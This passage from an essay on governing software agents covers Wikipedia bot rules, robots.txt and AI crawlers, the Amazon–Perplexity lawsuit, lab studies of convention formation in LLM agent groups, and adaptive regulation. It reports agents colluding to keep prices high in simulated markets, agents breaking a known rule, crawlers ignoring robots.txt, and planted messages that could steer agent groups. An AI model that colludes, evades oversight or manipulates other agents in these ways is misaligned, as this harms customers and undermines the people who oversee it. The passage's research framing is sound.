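Supervision of a Wikipedia bot continues after it is approved. The bot has its own account, so its edits are easy to find, and its operator has to answer complaints. The suggested rate under the policy is about one edit every ten seconds for ordinary work and one every five seconds for urgent work. If a bot malfunctions or does something it wasn't approved to do, an administrator can block it without waiting for a discussion. Other editors can undo its changes because the site keeps earlier versions of each page.

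At one edit every ten seconds, a single approved bot could make 8,640 edits a day, more than four times the daily total of all the agents on DseWiki in their busiest week. A speed limit on each account would have had little effect there, because the agents used thousands of names and the administrator had no operator to contact.

Approved bots can still undo each other's work. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) examined reverts, edits that undo earlier ones, in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor reverted other people three times. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years. Tsvetkova and her colleagues concluded that even simple bots designed to be helpful could produce lasting conflicts that their designers had not planned.

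R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker disagreed with that reading in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017). They repeated the analysis with later data, examined what the bots were changing, and found that most of the apparent fights were routine maintenance. For example, if editors rename an article and later change the name back, one bot might update the links after the first change and another might restore them after the second. The software records a revert, although both bots did their jobs and nobody disagreed.

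Geiger and Halfaker's argument is more convincing, because a count of reverts doesn't separate conflicts from updates. Comparing bots with people is also misleading, since a busy bot makes far more edits than a typical person. Geiger and Halfaker did find some real conflicts, but these were rare, and they credit the approval process with helping operators to coordinate. Their study can't show how much the approval process reduced conflict, because nobody has run the English Wikipedia without one for comparison. Most bots of that period also did narrow, repetitive tasks, which may have kept conflicts rare.

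AI systems put more strain on the process because they can write whole articles, and checking an article takes much longer than checking a link. In August 2025 editors of English Wikipedia made it easier to delete AI-written pages that showed signs that no human had reviewed them. In March 2026 they barred the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copy-editing and translation. An AI agent that edits by itself still needs approval as a bot. These cautious rules will keep out some good work. They also depend on operators disclosing their agents, because an agent with an ordinary account looks much like a person until someone examines what it writes.

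Slowing a useful bot also has drawbacks. In an earlier study, Geiger and Halfaker examined periods in 2011 when ClueBot NG, which removes vandalism within seconds, stopped working. People and other programs eventually removed the vandalism, but they took almost twice as long, and readers saw more of it in the meantime.

### From custom to standard: robots.txt

Website owners tried to govern crawlers without an approval process. In 1994 Martijn Koster, a web developer whose server had been strained by a badly written crawler, proposed that owners use a file called robots.txt to list the pages they wanted crawlers to avoid. Each entry names a crawler, or uses an asterisk for all of them, and then lists the parts of the site that are off limits. Few people ran crawlers, and they discussed the idea on the same mailing list. They agreed on it within months, although nobody could enforce it.

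That is very fast for a norm, and the norm lasted because both sides gained. Search engines needed pages to index and sent visitors in return, while a site owner who felt mistreated could block a crawler's internet address. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, formally adopted robots.txt only in September 2022, 28 years after Koster proposed it. The standard clarified how crawlers should read the file and warned that it is not a form of access control, so it was still up to site owners to penalize crawlers that ignored it.

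The bargain weakened two months later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies wanted text to train AI models, and later to answer questions without sending users to the original page. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, estimated in June 2025 that Google's crawler fetched 14 pages for each visitor Google sent back. The figure was about 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. These ratios may overstate the imbalance, because visits from phone apps can't always be traced to their source.

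Website owners responded by tightening their robots.txt files. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year they had fully restricted at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used collection for training AI, and at least 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The new restrictions affected everyone who obeyed the files, including some academic researchers and archivists, but not those who ignored them.

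Compliance with robots.txt is patchy. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), a Duke University study, tracked 130 identifiable bots for 40 days while varying the file on university websites. The stricter the instructions, the less likely bots were to follow them, and AI search crawlers seldom checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for access, estimated that about 13 per cent of requests from AI bots in the second quarter of 2025 ignored robots.txt, up from about 3 per cent at the end of 2024. TollBit profits when publishers worry about noncompliance, but the Duke study also found it. Both could miss crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers, and those crawlers are probably the least compliant.

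When somebody asks an AI agent to read a page, it is unclear whether the agent is acting as a crawler or as that person's browser, a question that didn't arise when Koster's file applied only to crawlers. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Amazon used robots.txt to refuse ChatGPT-User, the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the instruction isn't legally binding, so the bots' operator could ignore it.

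Since January 2025, a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force has been working on a shared vocabulary for website owners to state their preferences about AI's use of their content. An owner could, for example, allow search engines to index a page but refuse permission to train AI on it. The group missed its August 2025 target for finishing, partly because members disagreed about which uses to distinguish. A clearer vocabulary would help companies that want to comply. It would narrow the novelty gap but not the speed gap, since the preferences would be no more binding than robots.txt.

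Others have tried to give sites a way to keep crawlers out. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking known AI crawlers by default on new sites unless the owner let them in. Engineers are also developing digital signatures that would let a bot prove which company runs it. Cloudflare's blocking makes it practical for small sites to refuse crawlers when they could never track hundreds of them themselves, but it also gives one company considerable influence over which software can use the web.

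### Amazon and the shopping agents

Amazon has much more power over its website than a small publisher has, yet it has spent over a year in court trying to keep out one shopping agent. The agent is part of Comet, the AI company Perplexity's web browser. When a user asks for a product, the agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the shop, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*.

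Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to give the agent a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against breaking into computers, and a similar California law.

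On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop using the agent on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, suspended the order about a week later, before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. At the appeal hearing, one judge said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a Reuters story carried by Stockopedia. Another thought much depended on the right analogy, such as whether the user was handing Perplexity a key to Amazon's computers.

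The appeal court cancelled the order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026) explains why in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The law punishes a person or company that accesses a computer without permission. The court reasoned that the agent is a tool, not a person, and that the user's browser contacted Amazon, so on these facts the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the shop. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminals. They wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

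The court deliberately settled little else. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and a footnote left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, adds in a comment on McCarthy's article that the reasoning may encourage courts to examine how much a provider does for its users. A court might treat a provider that does enough as the one accessing the site, but companies can't yet tell how much is enough.

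*Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) reported that Amazon had asked the full appeal court to reconsider. The request failed. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported the latest ruling on 1 December: a district judge had cut back the amended suit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed. Thirteen months after Amazon first sued, no court has made a final decision on whether Perplexity's agent may shop on Amazon.

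Amazon acted against Muse, an assistant from Meta, without waiting for a court. It asked Meta to remove Amazon from the service, and when Meta declined, Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that customers saw a message saying an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had accepted. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment details.

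An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps and said those apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This is a good argument for making agents identify themselves, but a less persuasive one for letting Amazon refuse them all, because Amazon also earns money from advertisements that an agent may skip. Goldman thinks that site owners need to be able to repel hostile software but will claim more control than they need, and that customers could face legal trouble for using a tool on a site whose terms they never read.

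### Who controls entry

The alternative to making rules faster is to limit how much the software can do until people have judged it. A marketplace for boxes could let new agents place five orders at once and ask suppliers after a month whether the orders had caused any trouble. It could then raise the limit to 20, 80, 320 and 1,280, one step a month. An agent would have to wait four months before it could order from all 400 suppliers at once. If mass ordering proved harmless and would have saved each of 200 retailers $1,000 a month, the delay would cost them up to $800,000 in total.

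A small trial can also miss the main harm. Five orders at once would hardly affect suppliers, and even 400 from a single retailer might not. The harm might appear only when many retailers order this way and suppliers set aside stock for customers who were never going to buy it. The marketplace would therefore have to monitor total orders across all agents as it raised the limit.

Both the limit and the trial require someone who can refuse entry, and these communities differed greatly in that respect.

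| Place | Who can refuse entry | How they recognise the software | Whether they can undo harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchanges | Exchanges and the brokers that send them orders | Orders arrive through registered brokers | Often, by cancelling trades |
| Wikipedia | Administrators | Approved bots have named accounts and operators | Usually, by restoring an earlier version |
| Open web | Each site for itself | By a name that the operator can change or leave out | Seldom, once someone has copied a page |
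| Amazon's shop | Amazon | Agents can resemble a customer's own browser | Partly, through cancellations and returns |

Identification seems to matter most, since a limit is useless if an operator can return under another name. But it isn't enough by itself, because Knight Capital was a registered broker with a duty to check its own orders and still lost a very large sum in under an hour. Exclusion is also a real penalty for operators on exchanges and Wikipedia, who want continued access, but a crawler's operator may not care about being shut out of a site it has already copied.

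Amazon can identify and block some agents, but it competes with them for the same customers' attention. Wikipedia's volunteers discuss each bot in public and gain nothing from keeping out a good one. Stock exchanges have commercial interests, but the SEC invited public comment on their trading pause and had to approve it. A marketplace that limited mass ordering would also have a commercial interest if it earned a commission on every order or sold its own purchasing agent. Its limit would apply only to orders placed through the marketplace, so a retailer's agent could avoid it by emailing the 400 suppliers directly.

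## Laboratory experiments: how groups of AI agents form norms

Where nobody can keep agents out, as when retailers' agents email suppliers directly, the agents and their owners have to develop any shared expectations themselves. In laboratory games, groups of AI agents have settled on a common practice within about 15 rounds, without a leader or written rule. But those games reward agents for matching one another, and getting agents to do that is much easier than getting them to penalise profitable misconduct.

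### People naming a face

The standard game comes from research on people. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, paired volunteers online and showed both partners the same photograph of a face. Each player had 20 seconds to type a name for it. Players earned 50 cents each if their names matched and lost 25 cents each if they didn't, although no balance could fall below zero. Each then saw the other's answer and moved on to a new partner. Players didn't know how many people were in the game and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

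Suppose Ana types "Emma" and Ben types "Olivia". Because the names differ, each loses 25 cents. In the next round Ana tries Ben's name and meets Carla, who has also just seen "Olivia" and types it too. They earn 50 cents each, which gives them a reason to use the name again. Every match leads more people to expect "Olivia", so a small accidental lead can grow until everyone uses it, even though it is no better than "Emma".

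When people could play with anyone in their group, groups of 24 all agreed on one name between rounds 20 and 22, and a group of 96 took about as long. Neighbours soon agreed when each person could play with only four others, but separate neighbourhoods settled on different names, and no name spread to more than 45 per cent of a group. Purchasing agents that deal mainly with a few regular suppliers might also develop several local customs instead of one for the whole trade.

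Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, found that pairs of people playing a colour-matching game formed conventions more slowly when they knew more about the task or could see their partner's screen. When an experienced player joined a newcomer, the new pair agreed faster, but on a different ranking of colours from the one the experienced player had used.

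A determined minority can also overturn a settled convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people for ten groups and let each group agree on a name. Participants working for the researchers then switched to a different name and never gave it up. In the five groups where they made up 21 per cent of the members or less, an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, adding one more participant who worked for the researchers was enough to change the outcome.

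The researchers do not claim that 25 per cent is a universal threshold. In the simulations in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), winning over players who remember 12 of their partners' past choices takes a minority of about 24 per cent, and about 40 per cent if they remember 100. If players like the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10 per cent is enough. A trade whose members have long memories and a stake in its customs should therefore be harder to change than a group naming a photograph.

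### The same game with language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the people with copies of a language model. A typical group had 24 copies, which chose from ten letters instead of typing names. Each agent could see its last five games and its score, and gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. The agents were not told that they belonged to a group. The researchers tested four models released in 2023 and 2024, using only one model in each group.

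Groups running on three of the four models agreed on a letter by about round 15, while those running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents running on one of the newer models also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

The agents therefore needed about a quarter to a third fewer rounds than people, a modest advantage for software that is expected to act at machine speed. The agents chose from a short list of letters, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because people who chose from a list of ten names did about as well as people who typed freely.

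The gap could be much larger in clock time than in rounds if pairs of agents played simultaneously. People had at most 20 seconds a turn, so 22 rounds took them no more than seven minutes and 20 seconds, plus any waiting for partners. Ashery and colleagues give no times for their agents. If a choice took two seconds and all 12 pairs played at once, 15 rounds would take 30 seconds. But the simulation picks one pair at a time, so the same 180 games would take six minutes, only slightly less than people needed.

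So the agents are fast mostly because they take quick turns and play many games at once. That works when each game gives an immediate result. In the box trade, a supplier may not learn what a cancelled order has cost until it fails to sell the stock a week later. Fifteen such rounds would take 15 weeks, however quickly the agents placed their orders.

### Biases that appear only in groups

The groups settled on some letters more often than others, even though no letter was better than another. The clearest evidence comes from games with only two letters, Q and M. A single Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M.

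Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents responded to their first few games. An agent that had matched its partner nearly always repeated its letter, and one that had failed nearly always switched. These habits applied equally to both letters, so after one game the agents still chose M about half the time. After two failures, however, they favoured M. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85 per cent of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. By the third game, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time overall. Each agent then met others that already favoured M, which strengthened the preference until it was unanimous.

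The evidence of collective bias is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model in the study that Meta did not make. Its groups agreed on M in 26 runs and on Q in 14. Tossing a fair coin 40 times would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time, so this result could be due to chance. Collective bias is well established for some models, but a buyer can't assume that every model has it or that it always favours the same option.

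This matters for safety testing because developers usually test one agent at a time. A developer could ask a purchasing agent thousands of times whether it would place 400 orders and cancel 399, and find no tendency either way. But a market of copies of that agent could still drift towards the practice after a few rounds of responding to one another, and only a group test would reveal this.

The same bias changes how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. In these tests, every agent in the group began with only one letter in its memory, and the researchers added agents that always played the other letter.

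| Players | Minority needed to overturn the letter the group favours | Minority needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 3 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 42% | None: the group switched by itself |
| Llama 2 | 67% | 46% |

Claude's threshold is close to the one for people, which was between 21 and 25 per cent. The other models' thresholds are far from it, some lower and some higher. A single stubborn agent among 48 was enough to make a Llama 3 group give up its less favoured letter, while Llama 2 groups kept their favourite until two-thirds of the agents opposed it. Developers have since replaced all four models, and the Llama 3 figures rest on only three runs each. Even so, the figure of 25 per cent from the human experiments is not a reliable guide to how easily someone could manipulate a market of agents.

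Ashery and colleagues worry that an attacker could plant messages that turn a few agents into such a minority. An ordinary software supplier could have the same effect without an attack, because a company that runs a quarter of the agents in a market can change what they all do with one update, while a human campaigner has to win people over one by one. Whether the other agents would follow is unknown, partly because each group in these experiments ran on a single model and real markets mix several.

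### Learning to punish

A convention about names needs no enforcement, because an agent that plays the wrong letter automatically loses points and gains nothing by being different. A supplier that joined a boycott of retailers that practise mass ordering, however, would lose sales. Agents that agree on a letter in 15 rounds have therefore shown that they can coordinate, but not that they would uphold a norm when doing so is against their own interest.

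Some older experiments did study punishment. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster and colleagues trained simulated agents to forage for berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came later, so the agents struggled to connect it with the berry. In some groups, eating the berry was also taboo. An agent that ate it got a mark that other agents could see, and they earned points for punishing marked agents. The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it brought immediate punishment.

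Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. The agents' total rewards rose, even though they gave up good food and punished one another for eating it. Breaches of the taboo gave them more practice at punishing, and once enough agents punished reliably, the others had a reason to avoid the poisonous berry as well.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield had given a different argument for such "silly rules" in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019). In their model, members of a group are unsure how many others would punish a breach, and serious breaches may be too rare for them to find out. Frequent breaches of a trivial rule give them more evidence, so they learn sooner whether the group still enforces its norms. This would help with a weakness in Hadfield and Weingast's account of joint boycotts, where buyers can't show that they are willing to punish until somebody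 misbehaves.

Suppose box suppliers agreed to reject any order without a reference number in a set format. If retailers got the format wrong 200 times a year but committed only two serious breaches, the trivial rule would give suppliers 100 times as many chances to see whether others were enforcing the agreement. But rejecting a badly formatted order costs a supplier almost nothing, since the retailer will correct it and send it again. A supplier that rejects such orders every day may still be unwilling to turn away a large customer over a serious breach. Silly rules therefore help only if enforcing them predicts what people will do when enforcement is expensive.

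The berry experiment is also weak evidence about today's agents. Köster and colleagues chose both taboos and rewarded the agents for punishing violations, whereas people who join a boycott lose something by doing so. Their agents began with no knowledge of the world and had to discover punishment by trial and error. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about taboos and penalties, so it may gain little from practice at enforcing them.

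Newer experiments have tested whether language models will give up points to enforce norms. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents points to keep or put into a shared fund. The fund grew and everyone received an equal share, so the group did best if all contributed, but each agent did best by keeping its own points. Agents chose between a group whose members could spend points to punish one another and a group without punishment.

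When Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran a game of this kind with people in 2006, most participants avoided the group with punishment at first, but almost all had joined it by the end. Some of the language models kept contributing at high levels, some cooperated less over time, and some never adjusted their cooperation to what happened. OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less than some simpler models. An agent that reasons carefully about its own payoff may notice that punishing somebody reduces that payoff, and leave the punishing to others. The o1 models are old by now, but the result is a reason not to assume that more capable agents will be better at upholding norms.

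### Rules for simulated societies

In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera put agents into the video game Minecraft, where they paid taxes under a written law and voted on changes to it. The researchers assigned a few agents to campaign against taxes. These agents persuaded others to vote for lower taxes, and the agents then paid less. Voting let the agents change a rule, but it also gave influence to a few agents whose opinions the researchers had chosen, much like the stubborn players in the naming game.

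*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), by Kumar and colleagues, studied agents that had to gather resources and survive in a small simulated world under a short set of rules, which the researchers call a constitution. The agents did not vote on the rules. Instead, software repeatedly rewrote them, ran the simulation and kept the versions that scored best. The score ran from 0 to 1 and combined productivity, survival and the absence of conflict.

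| Rules | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules that encouraged hostility | 0 |
| "Be helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 |
| Rules written by Claude Opus 4.5, which knew how the score worked | 0.332 |
| Rules found by automated search | 0.556 |

The researchers describe the evolved rules as 123 per cent better than a human-designed baseline, but that baseline is the vague instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The improvement over the rules that Claude wrote is 67 per cent, which is still large and supports the earlier point that general principles give agents little guidance in particular cases.

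Under the evolved rules, communication fell to 0.9 per cent of the agents' actions, compared with 62.2 per cent under other rules. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), however, Piatti and colleagues had agents share resources such as a fishery and found that conversation was important for preventing overuse, though even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Talking takes time when agents are racing to gather food, but it helps when they have to divide a limited catch. A rule that automated search finds in one simulation may therefore work badly in another, and nobody knows which simulation a real market resembles.

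The search was also guided only by the score, although people might accept a less productive community in return for being able to discuss its rules. Kumar and colleagues decided what counted as a good society, and the agents had no say in it. That is harmless in a simulation, but a marketplace that used this method would impose its own idea of success on every buyer and supplier.

### A norm that harmed customers

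Agents may also agree on something harmful. In simulated markets where competing firms decide how much to produce, language-model agents have learned to divide the market among themselves and keep prices high. This convention works for the agents, since each one profits as long as the others keep to it, but customers pay more.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried to break up such collusion in *Institutional AI* (2026). They compared three versions of the market, with 90 runs of each. The first had no special rules. The second added a ban on collusion to the agents' instructions. The third had a public document that set out which conduct was allowed, what penalty each breach would bring and how an offender could return to good standing. In this version, software looked for evidence of coordination, applied the penalties and kept a permanent log.

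Severe collusion occurred in half the runs without rules. The published penalties reduced that to five runs out of 90 (5.6 per cent). They also lowered the average severity of collusion from 3.1 to 1.8 on the researchers' scale, a drop of 1.28 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The written ban alone made no reliable difference.

This is the most useful of the rule-making experiments because it separates knowing a rule from having a reason to obey it. The agents given the written ban colluded anyway, much as OpenAI's agents broke a known rule in attacking Hugging Face. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the system worked, since the successful version added monitoring, penalties and a route back together. Collusion was also easier to detect than it would be in a real market, where agents can communicate through channels that the regulator doesn't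 control. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, warns that agents under competitive pressure may treat institutions as obstacles to get around.

People, not the agents in that market, wrote the norm against collusion, and they based it on long-established competition law. Published penalties are therefore a promising remedy for the speed gap where a norm already exists, but none of these experiments shows how to settle an open question like mass ordering.

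### From laboratory games to real markets

How agents behave in these games depends partly on how researchers describe the game. Ashery and colleagues noticed that agents often treated a partner as an opponent, and sometimes gave up points to reduce the partner's score. The researchers' instructions call the naming game a "partnership game" and tell agents to examine the history of play. To check that their results did not depend on this wording, the researchers tried two other versions of the instructions and replaced the letters with random strings. Groups still reached agreement and still favoured one option. This is good evidence that the bias is real, although every version offered the same reward for matching. The experiments provide little evidence of how agents would behave if told to maximise a retailer's profit.

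Shared training data also makes it harder to tell whether a practice suits the agents that adopt it. If 24 people independently arrive at the same practice, that is some evidence that it suits them, but 24 copies of one model may only be repeating what the model learned. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, warn that language models may follow whatever most of their data supports, even when better evidence supports something else. Mixing models from different companies would reduce the problem but not remove it, because they learn from much of the same public text. Ashery and colleagues also found the bias in a version of Llama 3.1 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so instruction training can't be its only cause.

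What agents have to agree on also matters. *Synchronising institutions and value systems* simulates opinions and political representation, and its simulated people needed an institution to converge because local contact alone was never enough. The paper cautions against generalising from one kind of convention to another, since researchers have used everything from drawings to political opinions. Political opinions differ from a letter, which has no history and which nobody depends on for income. Agreement also looks harder outside the laboratory. According to a study that Ruan cites, agents on Moltbook completed only 6.7 per cent of the tasks they attempted together.

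A laboratory version of the box trade would come closer to the real difficulty. It would need retailers that gain from mass ordering, suppliers that lose from it, several different AI models, and costs that arrive days after the orders. It would also need people who could object to whatever the agents settled on. The collusion experiment represented customers only as a formula that turned the firms' output into a price, so there was nobody to complain about the agents' arrangement or help choose the penalties that ended it.

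## Policy trials: adaptive rules and delegated rule-making by people

Governments can consult the customers and suppliers whom a simulation leaves out, but they usually take years to do it. Officials who want to act sooner can set a date for revising a rule, issue an emergency rule and consult afterwards, let a few firms try something new under supervision, or leave the details to a standards body or private regulator. Each method shortens part of the lag, but few studies have tested whether it leads to better rules.

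### Review dates and expiry dates

Suppose a state agency caps purchasing agents at 20 simultaneous orders for the same goods and announces a review in a year. Until then, marketplaces have to report how many orders agents cancel. The agency then publishes the figures, hears from retailers and suppliers, and keeps, changes or drops the cap. An expiry date is stricter, because the cap lapses unless the agency renews it.

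Adaptive rules and delegated rule-making both shorten the decision stage. The agency can act on less evidence because it has promised to review the rule later, when it will have better data. But a review date doesn't help anyone notice mass ordering in the first place.

Few American regulators work this way. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US health, safety and environmental programmes that had committed in advance to re-examining their rules and also made a systematic effort to collect new facts for the purpose. They found only five. One was the Environmental Protection Agency's review of air quality standards, which is due every five years and includes advice from an independent scientific committee. Even these reviews run late. The agency finished reviews of the ozone standard in 1997, 2008, 2015 and 2020, with 11 years between the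 first two. Outsiders can sue when a review is late, which probably helps to keep the system going.

A duty to review can also become a formality. In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), GAO found that reviews required by a small-business law usually led to no change, while reviews that agencies chose to do more often led to new action. The comparison is a little unfair to required reviews, since agencies presumably choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty.

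Expiry dates force a decision, though legislators often decide to carry on as before. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. The government's power to demand business records kept an expiry date and came up for renewal in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that officials had used it to collect telephone records in bulk. Congress then ended the bulk collection. The deadline mattered that time because Snowden's disclosure had given legislators important new information since the previous renewal.

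An expiry date has another drawback for rules that traders enforce themselves. In the earlier example from Hadfield and Weingast's model, joining a boycott cost buyer B 35, and an honest seller saved B 15 a round. If the rule has only two rounds left, those savings are worth about 26 today, so B will not join. The seller can then cheat freely near the end, which gives B less reason to join a boycott in earlier rounds, and the arrangement can fail from the first round. This problem doesn't arise if traders expect the rule to be renewed or if an agency imposes the penalties.

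The EU's AI Act contains a milder form of planned revision. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses. It can add a use without new legislation, but only within fields that legislators have already listed, such as employment and education. The Commission could therefore respond fairly quickly to a new kind of recruitment agent, but not to the mass ordering of boxes.

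### Acting first and consulting later

An American agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before it issues a rule. It can skip this step if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. The rule then takes effect immediately, and the agency can invite comments afterwards and use them to confirm, amend or withdraw it. For a slow agency such as OSHA, which regulates workplace safety, skipping the earlier comment period can save years.

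The later consultation doesn't always happen. GAO reported in *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) that agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules without a prior proposal between 2003 and 2010. In GAO's sample, agencies asked for comments on 77 such rules but never responded to those they received on 26. A rule made in haste can therefore stay in force because nobody reconsiders it. An expiry date would correct this, and the SEC used one when it approved trading pauses as a trial.

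If workers face grave danger, OSHA can use a separate emergency power to issue a standard immediately, but it has to produce a permanent one within six months. OSHA used this power nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down all or part of five of those standards. It didn't try again until the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its rule on vaccination and testing at large employers, ten weeks after OSHA issued it. An agency that moves fast still needs enough evidence to satisfy a judge, and it may have to find that evidence after the rule is in force.

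China regulated chatbots quickly, with rules that it called interim. The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes how China's standards administration then turned the broad requirements into tests. A developer needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones.

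These rules are unusually precise for such a new technology, although Hadfield and Clark add that their effect on the quality and cost of chatbots is still unknown. The government could move quickly partly because a one-party state can settle contested values by itself. For instance, providers must follow "core socialist values", and they had no election or independent court in which to dispute that requirement. The measures also have no expiry date, although they are called "interim".

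### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try a product on real customers under close supervision, sometimes with temporary relief from ordinary rules. In the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016, a firm applies with a new product, agrees how many customers it will serve and for how long, sets up safeguards for them, and reports the results. Most tests last about six months. A regulator of the box trade could let ten retailers use mass ordering for six months, make them pay for any stock that suppliers wasted, and add up the cost.

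Sandboxes shorten the noticing stage because they give firms a reason to show officials new conduct before it spreads. They also supply facts for the decision that follows, but the best-known research doesn't address whether officials use them. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, found that firms in the British sandbox were more likely to raise capital than comparable firms outside it, and raised about 15 per cent more over the next two years. This is useful evidence about investors, but a sandbox could have the same effect on funding even if regulators learned nothing from it.

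Utah is a small example of a sandbox feeding into a rule. In 2024 the state opened an office of AI policy that can grant companies temporary relief from state regulations while it studies what they do. Its staff chose mental-health chatbots as their first subject and made an agreement with a start-up, ElizaChat. In March 2025, about eight months after the office opened, the governor signed a law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies may do with users' data. Legislators could consult the office about the chatbots, though one case can't show that the sandbox made the law better.

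Sandboxes depend on volunteers, and a retailer that profits from a doubtful practice may not want to draw attention to it. Suppliers also need protection from losses caused by someone else's experiment. The AI Act requires every EU country to have an AI sandbox. It sensibly exempts a company that follows its agreed plan in good faith from fines under the Act, but the company must still compensate anyone it harms.

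### Leaving the details to standards bodies

Legislators often state a general duty and leave engineers to work out what it means in practice. A standards body convenes a committee, circulates drafts, and publishes the result when enough members agree. Legislators can then cite the standard in law, so companies that follow it count as complying. In principle this shortens the decision stage, since experts can revise a standard without going back to a legislature.

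Delegating rule-making doesn't always save time. In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which was one of the official reasons for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems. A committee that works by consensus may be no faster than a parliament when its members have competing products.

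Hadfield and Clark have a different complaint, which they call a democratic deficit. Most of the experts who write standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) work for companies that will have to follow them. The public can't comment on drafts in the ordinary way and has to pay to read the finished standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for ISO's 14 AI standards in 2022. The EU's highest court ruled in March 2024 that standards cited in European law must be free to read, which addresses the cost but not who writes them.

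Private standards worked well enough for steam boilers in the 1830s because everyone agreed that the goal was to prevent explosions. ISO has also published a technical report with statistical measures of bias in AI systems, but people disagree deeply about which measure is fair. Hadfield and Clark argue that opening the standards committees to more members would not solve this, because engineers have no authority to settle such a question, even if they consult others. Mass ordering is more like the bias case, because an engineer can count cancelled orders, but deciding how many a supplier should have to accept means choosing between two groups' incomes.

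### Regulatory markets

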